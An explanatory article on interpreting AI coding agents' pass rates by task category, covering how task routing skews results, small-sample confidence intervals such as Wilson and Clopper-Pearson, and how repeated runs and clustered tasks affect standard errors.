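# How to read AI agents' pass rates by task category when tasks are selected and samples are small

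## What does a pass rate for one category measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, taking an action such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web, then using the result to choose the next one. Companies and researchers usually measure an agent by its pass rate, the share of its attempts that succeed, and many report that rate separately for each kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its coding agents succeeded without human help at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs that involved writing code for running and serving models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Whether such figures show what an agent is good at depends mostly on which tasks it was given and what counted as success.

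A task is a piece of work with a fixed statement and a way to judge the result, for instance "repair this login error so that these tests pass". A run is one attempt at a task. A scaffold, or "harness", is the software that gives the model tools, keeps its state and turns its output into actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats the model and scaffold together as the agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach. It analysed results from 22 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems, and found that rankings of whole agents were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the underlying models were less reliable, at 0.15 to 0.84. A model's pass rate in one scaffold may therefore not carry over to another.

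A pass rate also depends on how each run is judged. An automated check is a program or model that decides whether a run passed, without a human judge. For code, it is usually a set of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, a run passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others. For written answers or conversations, a second language model often marks the result against a list of criteria. Errors in these checks can raise or lower a category's rate. Some published success rates don't use an automated check. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from five coding agents and counted a pull request as a success if people on the project decided to merge it, although merged code can still contain bugs.

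A category is a set of tasks that a report groups together, such as bug fixes or documentation. In the data that Pinna and colleagues used, a language model assigned the labels. A change that repairs a bug and adds a test for it could plausibly be labeled as either a bug fix or a test.

Routing is any decision, by a person or a program, about which tasks an agent gets. Often a developer chooses what to hand over. GitHub suggests in its documentation that users start its Copilot agent on simpler tasks, such as fixing bugs or updating documentation, and lists complex, broadly scoped work among the tasks they may prefer to do themselves. Routing can also be automated. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a classifier assigns each question to an AI assistant, the default, or to a human before anyone answers it. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating several agents,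 describes a router that learns from past outcomes which agent is likely to succeed at each kind of request.

### One rate, many success probabilities

A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. For a given agent, each task has a success probability, which is the share of runs that would pass if the agent attempted the task many times. It might be 90% on one task and 50% on another. The probability also depends on the agent, since one agent may nearly always complete a task that another usually fails. It depends on the check too, since a stricter check lowers the probability even if the agent's work doesn't change.

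A pass rate averages these probabilities over a mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give about the smallest example possible. A population contains two tasks. One comes up with probability 0.75, and the agent succeeds at it with probability 0.2. The other comes up with probability 0.25, and there the agent succeeds with probability 0.8. The chance that a single run on a randomly drawn task passes is

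0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35.

The 35% pass rate is a weighted average of the agent's chances on the two tasks, and neither chance is itself 35%. Swapping the two weights would raise the pass rate to 65% without any change in the agent. An agent with a 35% chance on both tasks would also score 35% on the original mix, but its user would gain nothing by sorting the tasks, while a user of the agent in the example can learn to hand over the easy task and keep the hard one.

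Reporting results by category makes them depend less on the mix of tasks. Pinna and colleagues found that projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 66.0% of fixes, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will tend to have a higher overall rate than an equally able one that mostly fixes bugs. Two agents can also rank differently in one category than they do overall. The coding agent Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than OpenAI's Codex (61.6% against 77.9%) but a higher one on changes to tests (64.7% against 59.6%).

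A category's pass rate still depends on its mix of easy and hard tasks. "Bug fixes," for example, can include both a misspelled variable name and a fault that appears once a month under heavy load. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes how two models can score nearly the same on a benchmark of mostly easy questions yet differ clearly on the harder mix that the evaluator cares about. I see no reason why the same couldn't happen within a single category.

 

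### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. A software company recorded three months of tasks that it could have given to a coding agent. "Eligible" counts the tasks of each kind that the agent had the tools and access to attempt. "Routed" counts the eligible tasks that team leads gave to the agent, which ran each one once. "Passed" counts the runs that passed the automated check. Coverage is routed divided by eligible. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. A migration moves software to a new framework or database.

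| Category (invented data) | Passed | Routed | Eligible | Pass rate on routed tasks | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 19 | 20 | 25 | 95% | 80% |
| Bug fixes | 41 | 60 | 150 | 68% | 40% |
| Refactoring | 6 | 8 | 40 | 75% | 20% |
| Migrations | 3 | 3 | 30 | 100% | 10% |
| All | 69 | 91 | 245 | 76% | 37% |

Dividing passed tasks by routed tasks still requires deciding which attempts to count in the denominator. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of work on professional spreadsheets, leaves out attempts that end in an error, including those that hit its 60-minute limit. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, counts every run without a passing final submission as a failure. Suppose five of the 19 failed bug fixes in the table had timed out. Counting them as failures gives 41 of 60, or 68%; leaving them out gives 41 of 55,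 or 75%. The lower figure is probably more useful to someone who has waited an hour and received nothing.

When some tasks are run more often than others, the pass rate also depends on whether it is averaged over runs or over tasks. If an agent passes one task nine times out of nine and fails another on its only run, it has passed 90% of its runs, but the average of the two tasks' pass rates is 50%. *GDP.xlsx* averages over tasks, so tasks with more runs don't get more weight.

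### Four quantities behind one percentage

In the narrowest sense, the 68% for bug fixes is the score on those 60 bugs. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring enterprise AI systems, treats such a score as a census. The evaluator has covered the whole list, so the choice of tasks adds no sampling error. The score still depends partly on chance, since some of the 60 outcomes would change on a second run. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes the corresponding quantity for its own 480 tasks as the probability that an agent passes a single run on a task picked uniformly at random. A team needs this quantity to tell whether an update has made its agent worse on known work. It can run the old and new versions on the same 60 bugs and compare the scores.

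A company choosing an agent from a published benchmark needs the pass rate on similar new tasks, because the benchmark doesn't include the company's own bugs. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider supply of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the other questions the benchmark could have contained, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Estimating the rate on new tasks also assumes that the benchmark tasks are representative. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) states that benchmark tasks are a convenience sample and that running more of them does not remove the resulting bias.

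In the invented record, "similar" bugs are the kind that team leads tend to hand to the agent. The 60 bugs are of that kind, but the other 90 may be quite different. If the company is considering sending every bug to the agent, it needs the all-task pass rate, which is the rate the agent would have on all 150. It also needs that rate to decide how many engineers to keep on bug fixing after such a change.

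One way to adjust an observed mix of tasks to a target like this is to reweight the results. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, averages the success rates for groups of tasks, weighting each group by its share of the target population. If the groups are the four categories and the weights are their shares of the eligible tasks, the invented company's overall rate is 76%, the same as before to the nearest percent. But this calculation assumes that, within each category, the agent would do as well on the tasks it never got as on those it did. Huang calls a comparison between agents "unsupported" if the target includes a group in which one of them has no runs. Three runs on migrations would be enough to avoid that label. But if migrations were split into small and large ones, and all three runs were on small ones, there would be no evidence about large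 migrations. How well the data seem to cover the target therefore depends on how finely the tasks are grouped.

The routed pass rate is the agent's pass rate on the tasks it currently gets. The company needs this rate for next quarter's budget if nobody plans to change the routing. At 68%, a person will need to redo or repair roughly one bug fix in three. As long as team leads keep choosing the same way from a similar stream of work, next quarter's routed bugs are the "similar new tasks", and the pass rate on those tasks is the same as the routed rate. If the leads become bolder or more cautious about what they assign, the two rates will differ. The routed rate depends on both the agent and the leads' choices, so it can change even if the agent doesn't.

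OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports success on the tasks that the company's researchers chose to give their agents, as judged by an AI classifier, and leaves out cases with uncertain outcomes. EconoTimes reported that, with the November figures, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the rise in success over time does not isolate a change in capability. These are routed pass rates, so they do not measure how the agents would do on all of the company's research work.

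Team leads rarely choose bugs at random. If the invented company had drawn its 60 bugs at random from the 150, the 68% pass rate could have served as an estimate of all four quantities, though with different margins of uncertainty.

### Three out of three

Migrations have the highest pass rate in the table, at 100%, so it is easy to believe that the agent is best at them. Many migrations repeat the same edit, the existing tests show whether the software still runs, and the agent has no recorded failures in this category. A manager could reasonably use this result to give the agent all 30 migrations next time.

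In the data of Pinna and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code has the highest acceptance rate for documentation, at 92.3%. The agent had only 139 pull requests in total, and 9.4% of them were documentation, so 12 of 13 were accepted. Pinna and colleagues flag the figure as based on few cases, but someone copying the number into a slide can easily leave the flag out.

The record of the three migrations doesn't show how often an agent that passes only two-thirds of migrations would pass all three, or whether the migrated software worked beyond passing the tests. It also doesn't show why the team leads picked those three out of 30, or what would have happened with the other 27. Nor does it show whether anyone would have singled out migrations if another category had had the highest pass rate.

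## How much can a category with only a few tasks tell?

An agent that passes two-thirds of migrations in the long run will pass three in a row about 30% of the time, because 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 is 8/27. An agent that passes only half of them will do so 12.5% of the time. So an agent that scores three out of three, as in the invented table, could have any of a wide range of long-run pass rates, including mediocre ones.

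An interval expresses that range as two numbers, the lowest and highest true pass rates compatible with the results at a stated level, usually 95%. A method for making 95% intervals works correctly if about 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true rate. The true rate here is the routed pass rate, so an interval for migrations doesn't apply to the 27 that the team leads kept.

### The usual interval

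Most error bars start from the standard error, which measures how much a pass rate would vary if the evaluator repeated the exercise with new tasks. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the true rate. A single run then differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference, or variance, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For n independent runs the variances add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the number of passes by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

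SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This formula holds even when the tasks in a category differ a lot in difficulty, as long as each task is a separate random draw from the same kind of work and the agent runs it once. Repeated runs of one task, or groups of closely related tasks, need a different formula.

According to the central limit theorem, an average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. The standard error depends on p, which is unknown, so the usual method substitutes the observed rate. The "normal interval" is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 of these estimated standard errors. For the 41 bug fixes out of 60, the standard error is 6.0 percentage points, which gives a reasonable interval of 57% to 80%.

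For migrations the observed rate is 1, so 1 − p is zero, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this would mean that three passes prove the agent never fails. For documentation the interval runs from 85% to 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the interval goes past 100% whenever the share of failures is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). With 20 tasks that threshold is 16%, so 17 passes are enough to push the interval past 100%. They found both problems in real results from a test of tool use with 20 questions.

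The bootstrap, a popular alternative, involves resampling the observed results thousands of times and measuring how much the pass rate varies. It doesn't help with migrations because all three results were passes, so every resample has the same 100% pass rate.

### Three intervals for small samples

The Wilson interval, from 1927, repairs the weak step. The normal interval uses the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates and, for each one, uses the standard error that this rate would imply. It keeps a candidate p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic for S passes in n tasks, with z = 1.96, gives

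(S + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z/(n + z²)) × √(S(n − S)/n + z²/4).

The interval's center lies closer to 50% than the observed rate does, as if the evaluator had added about two passes and two failures to the record. When every task passes, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For three migrations, the lower limit is 3/6.84, or 44%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, avoids the bell curve altogether and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit L is the rate at which S or more passes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit U is the rate at which S or fewer passes would have that probability:

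Σ (k from S to n) C(n, k) Lᵏ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Σ (k from 0 to S) C(n, k) Uᵏ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tasks pass. U is 100% if every task passes, and L is 0% if none does. For three passes out of three, the first equation reduces to L³ = 0.025, so L is 29%. An agent with a true pass rate of 44%, Wilson's lower limit, would pass all three tasks about 8% of the time. The exact method sets that probability at 2.5%, so its lower limit is below Wilson's.

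The third method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which states how plausible each true rate was before any results came in, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, then after S passes and n − S failures the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. This is the Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. After three passes out of three, the probability that the true rate is below x is x⁴, so the limits are the fourth roots of 0.025 and 0.975, or 40% and 99%. It is slightly odd that the interval excludes 100%, since three straight passes are no evidence against that rate. This happens because the method cuts off 2.5% at each end regardless of the data.

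| Category (invented data) | Passed | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 75–100% | 76–99% |
| Bug fixes | 41 of 60 | 57–80% | 56–79% | 55–80% | 56–79% |
| Refactoring | 6 of 8 | 45–105% | 41–93% | 35–97% | 40–93% |
| Migrations | 3 of 3 | 100–100% | 44–100% | 29–100% | 40–99% |

The choice of method hardly matters for the 60 bug fixes but matters a great deal for the three migrations. Even so, the three sounder methods support the same practical conclusion, that the agent might fail more than half of similar migrations or almost none. The Wilson interval for refactoring contains the one for bug fixes, so the company can't tell which of the two the agent does better.

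### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), and they repeated this five times with new random numbers. Then they built each kind of interval on each set and counted how often it contained the true rate.

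Normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true pass rate too rarely. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Beta intervals contained it about as often as their stated level at every sample size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

If a category has three tasks and all true pass rates are equally likely, then zero, one, two and three passes are equally likely too. The 95% normal interval has zero width after zero or three passes, so it misses the true rate in half of all cases. Its average coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, is therefore just under 50%. The Wilson interval averages 96% and the Clopper-Pearson interval more than 99%. With ten tasks, the normal interval's average coverage rises to about 77%.

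The Beta interval had an advantage in the main simulation because the true rates came from the same flat distribution as its prior, which guarantees that a 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tested true rates that clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Beta intervals were then too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of tasks grew, and the intervals generally still did at least as well as normal intervals.

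An interval's average coverage across many true rates can also hide rates at which its coverage is lower. If the true pass rate for migrations is 43%, the agent passes all three tasks about 8% of the time. The 95% Wilson interval then starts at 44% and excludes the true rate, so it contains the true rate only 92% of the time. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is wider, but it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The extra width may be worthwhile for a team if overconfidence would have serious consequences.

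Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Beta interval for a single pass rate, and both take only a line or two of code. To compare two rates in a small sample, they recommend the Bayesian method, partly because it gives the probability that one rate is higher than the other. On the invented data, with flat priors, the probability that the true rate for documentation is higher than the one for bug fixes is 99%. For migrations against bug fixes it is 78%, so there is still a 22% chance that the agent is worse at migrations, even though they have the better score. Both figures assume that someone chose the pair before seeing the results, since picking the most striking pair out of many raises the risk of a false finding.

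Two pass rates can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that two 95% intervals that only just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, much stronger evidence than the usual threshold of 0.05. The overlap between the Wilson intervals for documentation (76–99%) and bug fixes (56–79%) is therefore not enough to conclude that the two categories could well have the same rate. It is better to calculate an interval or a probability for the difference directly.

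### When the normal interval is good enough

The normal interval works well in a large evaluation. It is easy to compute by hand, works for scores that aren't simply pass or fail, such as the share of requirements met, and extends fairly easily to clustered tasks and to two agents run on the same tasks. It also gives practically the same answer as the alternatives. For 700 passes in 1,000 tasks, the normal interval is 67.2% to 72.8% and the Wilson interval is 67.1% to 72.8%.

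Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They argue for using the other methods by default because these are about as easy to use, do no worse in large samples, and spare the evaluator from judging whether a sample is large enough. Arawjo likewise considers the normal interval largely accurate for large benchmarks but a poor choice below about 30 tasks. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a cutoff. Their 92.5% at 100 tasks is a real shortfall, but it probably wouldn't change many decisions.

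A cutoff based only on the number of tasks is also inadequate, because the count of the rarer outcome matters too. Suppose an agent passes 998 of 1,000 tasks and fails two. The normal interval goes slightly above 100% and implies a failure rate of at most 0.5%, while the Wilson interval allows up to 0.7%. Someone staffing a team to clean up after the agent would need to plan for nearly half as many failures again if they used the Wilson upper limit.

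How much a category's pass rate can tell depends on the number of tasks in that category, even when the benchmark is large. Bowyer and colleagues make this point about large benchmarks that report sub-tasks separately. They mention FrontierMath, which had about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Categories are often small because tasks are expensive to produce. They report that a dataset of 510 labeled legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

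Some published error bars are narrower than any of these intervals because they show only one standard error on each side. Arawjo notes that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value. For the bug fixes, it would run from 62% to 74%, about half the width of the 95% interval. If an error bar is unlabeled, readers need to find out which kind it is before using it to compare results.

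### How many tasks are enough?

The same formulas can be turned around to plan an evaluation. Suppose a team wants to know a pass rate to within 10 points either way. The standard error is largest when the true rate is 50%, so planning for 50% is the cautious choice. Setting 1.96 × √(0.25/n) equal to 0.10 gives

n = (1.96/0.10)² × 0.25 ≈ 96 tasks.

Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number of tasks needed, to about 384. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026), a comparison of ways to present code to agents, sampled tasks from four benchmarks, using success rates from a pilot study to set sample sizes for a 5-point margin at 95% confidence. If a pilot suggests a rate of 80%, the formula gives 246 tasks instead of 384. But the 5-point margin applies only to the benchmark as a whole. A category with a quarter of the tasks has a margin of about 10 points, and one with a sixteenth has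 a margin of about 20.

Comparing two categories takes more data, since both rates are uncertain. Suppose the true rates are 70% and 80%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With n tasks in each category, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances:

(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)/n = 0.37/n.

The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.10 = 2.80 × √(0.37/n) gives

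n = (2.80/0.10)² × 0.37 ≈ 290 tasks in each category.

The invented company had 30 eligible migrations in three months. Even if the agent were given all of them, reaching 290 would take more than two years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the agent several times. Large differences can be detected with far fewer tasks. By the same calculation, telling 70% from 90% takes about 59 tasks per category.

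Sometimes a team only wants to show that an agent is reliable enough, and hopes to see no failures. If the true pass rate were p, the chance of n straight passes would be pⁿ. The team can rule out rates below p with 95% confidence once pⁿ is 5% or less, so it needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(p) straight passes.

| To show a true pass rate of at least | Straight passes needed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 |
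| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

The number of straight passes needed to rule out a given failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate, which gives 30 passes for 10%, 60 for 5% and 300 for 1%. Unlike the intervals above, this calculation is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk of overrating the agent. On the same basis, three straight passes show with 95% confidence that the true pass rate is at least 37%.

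Requiring a perfect record can also reject good agents. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% passes all 29 tasks only about 23% of the time, so the team will usually reject it even though it exceeds the 90% target. If the team decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs 46 tasks instead of 29 to support the same 90% claim. A faulty check can also produce a perfect record by itself.

### A benchmark with small categories

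*TensorBench* (2026) tests coding agents on changes to a software framework for tensor computations, and reports the number of tasks next to each category's pass rates. The agent listed as Claude 4.7 passed 129 of 199 tasks, or 65% (Wilson interval 58–71%), and Codex 5.5 passed 117, or 59% (52–65%).

The largest category, changes to the framework's programming interface, has 99 tasks, about the number needed for a 10-point margin of error. The order reverses here, with Codex 5.5 passing 61.6% of tasks, two points ahead of Claude 4.7. But the Wilson interval for Codex 5.5 is 52% to 71%, so a two-point lead is far too small to show that it is the better agent for this kind of work.

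The two smallest categories have at most eight tasks each, and *TensorBench* warns that a single task can swing their rates. With eight tasks, one more pass raises the rate by 12.5 points, and going from seven passes to eight moves the Wilson interval from 53–98% to 68–100%. The benchmark also has only five refactoring tasks, compared with 194 that add features, and treats them separately. The interval would be 57–100% for an agent that passed all five and 0–43% for one that failed all five. The refactoring tasks can therefore distinguish an excellent agent from a very poor one, but they can't show much more than that.

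Categories of this size are not unusual. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on business management software, has 101 tasks. Inventory, the largest named area, has 21 of them, while customer relations and service have three each. Even for inventory, a pass rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Breaking the results down by area could still help developers find failures worth reading, but it would be a poor way to rank agents. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), which covers the engineering of machine learning systems, gives 95% intervals for each agent's overall completion rate and breaks completion down by stage of work. An interval for a single stage would be wider than the overall one, unless the agent passes or fails nearly everything in that stage.

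### Too few long tasks

The nonprofit METR has the same shortage among the hardest tasks in its test suite. It measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to task length and finding where it crosses 50%. For a strong agent, the horizon depends heavily on the results in one small category, the very long tasks, although it isn't that category's pass rate.

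METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon estimate rose only from 289 to 320 minutes, but its 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729, so the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. This is in line with how a simple pass rate would behave. At a rate of 50%, going from 14 tasks to 31 narrows the Wilson margin from 23 points to 17.

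The improvement didn't last, because the next model was more capable. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks and to the model nearly passing everything in the suite. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it for the same reason that three passes out of three leave the upper limit at 100%. Successes on long tasks rule out a short horizon, but only failures can rule out a very long one, and the model had few failures.

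With so few informative tasks, each one can change the estimate a lot. In an interview quoted in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

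More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, if METR could find programmers willing to spend weeks on it. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

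Very high pass rates are similarly hard to establish with few tasks. METR says it doesn't report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time because doing so would take many more tasks, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 299 straight passes in the table above give a rough idea of how many tasks are needed.

METR's intervals reflect the limited number of tasks and runs, but treat the human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the times could have a larger effect. If it were as large as the typical difference between people, it would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, and adding tasks with the same error would not reduce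 the shift.

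## Is it better to repeat tasks or to add new ones?

If a team wants to know how an agent will do on similar new tasks, a run on a new task usually adds more information than another run on an old one. Running eight refactoring tasks ten times each produces 80 results, but the repeats help much less than they seem to. New tasks are expensive, however, while rerunning an old one takes only computing time. Repeats can still be better when new tasks cost far more than runs, or when the question is about the old tasks themselves.

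### Two sources of variance

Suppose a team runs an agent N times on each of M tasks from one category. Let q be the agent's success probability on a single task. The team wants to know p, the average of q over all tasks in the category. The observed pass rate can differ from p because the M tasks are easier or harder than average, or because the agent was lucky or unlucky in its runs.

Let V be the variance of q from task to task. Even if the team knew q exactly for each of its tasks, the average over M randomly drawn tasks would have variance V/M. A single run adds a variance of q(1 − q), and averaging N runs of the same task divides this by N. If W is the average of q(1 − q) over all tasks, the runs contribute W/(NM) in total. The two parts add up:

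variance of the pass rate = (V + W/N)/M.

The error in a pass rate comes partly from which tasks were chosen and partly from randomness between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both parts, but repeating tasks reduces only the second. Miller (2024) applied this split to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Milletarì and Kundu derive it for agents.

W also equals p(1 − p) − V, so with one run per task the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/M, whose square root is the usual standard error.

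For example, if a category has p = 0.7 and V = 0.10, then W = 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11. The agent passes some of these tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

| Design (invented example) | Total runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 tasks, once each | 8 | 16.2 points |
| 8 tasks, ten times each | 80 | 11.8 points |
| 8 tasks, unlimited repeats | – | 11.2 points |
| 16 tasks, once each | 16 | 11.5 points |
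| 32 tasks, once each | 32 | 8.1 points |

Sixteen runs on 16 tasks do slightly better than 80 runs on eight.

Repeats help less when more of the variance comes from differences between tasks. That share, V/(V + W), is called the intraclass correlation. Unlimited repeats multiply the variance of the estimated pass rate by this share, while doubling the number of tasks halves that variance. If the share is above 0.5, doubling the tasks reduces the variance more than any number of repeats. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the share by running OpenAI models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. Unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by 45% at a share of 0.30, but by only 12% at 0.77.

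Mustahsan and colleagues also show how to split a fixed number of runs, B. The variance is then V/M + W/B. Only V/M depends on the split, and it shrinks as tasks are added, so it is best to use as many tasks as possible and to repeat them only once there are no new ones to add. With 400 runs and V five times as large as W, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks run 40 times each.

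### Why 80 runs are not 80 results

Ten runs of one task share whatever makes that task easy or hard. If an agent has failed a task nine times, a tenth failure adds little information. Treating the 80 runs in the example as independent gives a standard error of √(0.21/80), or 5.1 points, less than half the correct 11.8. The 80 runs provide about as much information as 15 tasks run once each.

Milletarì and Kundu made the same comparison on simulated data, with 20 tasks run 20 times each. The pass rate was 48% whether they grouped the runs by task or pooled all 400, but the standard error was 7.3 points with grouping and 2.5 points with pooling.

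Mustahsan and colleagues give √(p(1 − p)/(MN)) as the standard error for repeated runs. This formula treats every run as independent, so if tasks differ in difficulty, it understates the standard error when estimating the pass rate on new tasks.

It is safer to calculate a pass rate for each task and treat those M rates as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √M is the standard error, and it already includes both kinds of variance. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the evaluation software Inspect does this when the user asks for repeats. With only eight tasks, the margin should be about 2.36 standard errors instead of 1.96, because eight rates give only a rough estimate of their spread. In the example, the 95% interval would be about 42% to 98%, whereas entering 56 passes out of 80 into the Wilson formula would give 59% to 79%.

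### Related tasks

Different tasks can also overlap in what they measure. Bugs from one repository share a test suite, a coding style and a set of dependencies, and an agent that can't install the dependencies may fail all of them. Miller brought the standard remedy, the clustered standard error, from the social sciences to language model evaluation. For n tasks with scores s and an overall pass rate s̄, it is

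SE² = (1/n²) × Σ (over clusters) [Σ (over tasks in the cluster) (s − s̄)]².

If the tasks in a cluster tend to pass or fail together, their deviations from the average tend to have the same sign, so the square of their sum is larger than it would be for unrelated tasks, whose deviations mostly cancel.

Miller found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and by only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

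When tasks come in clusters of equal size m, the variance of the pass rate is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for unrelated tasks, where r is the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same cluster. Suppose the invented company's 60 bug fixes came from 12 repositories, five from each, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is then 2.2, the standard error rises from 6.0 to 8.9 points, and the 60 bugs give about as much information as 27 unrelated ones. In that case, bugs from new repositories would add more information than further bugs from the same 12.

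Anthropic advises clustering on whatever unit was drawn at random, such as the passage in a reading test. The company needs to cluster by repository if it wants to know how the agent will do on other repositories, but not if it cares only about these 12 and drew bugs at random within each.

The formula also needs a reasonable number of clusters. If all eight refactoring tasks come from one repository, their deviations add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. This wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, as the normal interval does after three passes out of three.

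### How much agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, or piece of text. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. Each combination's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

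Since the 500 tasks never changed, this variation comes only from the runs. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a W of 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11, the same as in the worked example. In a category of 20 tasks, the standard deviation would be about 7.5 points, so two runs of the same agent could easily differ by 10 points.

Even at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce differences between runs. The standard deviation didn't fall for any of the combinations. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two zero-temperature runs on a bug in the web framework Django that were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Lowering the temperature can also change the pass rate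 being measured. In one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview's pass rate dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%.

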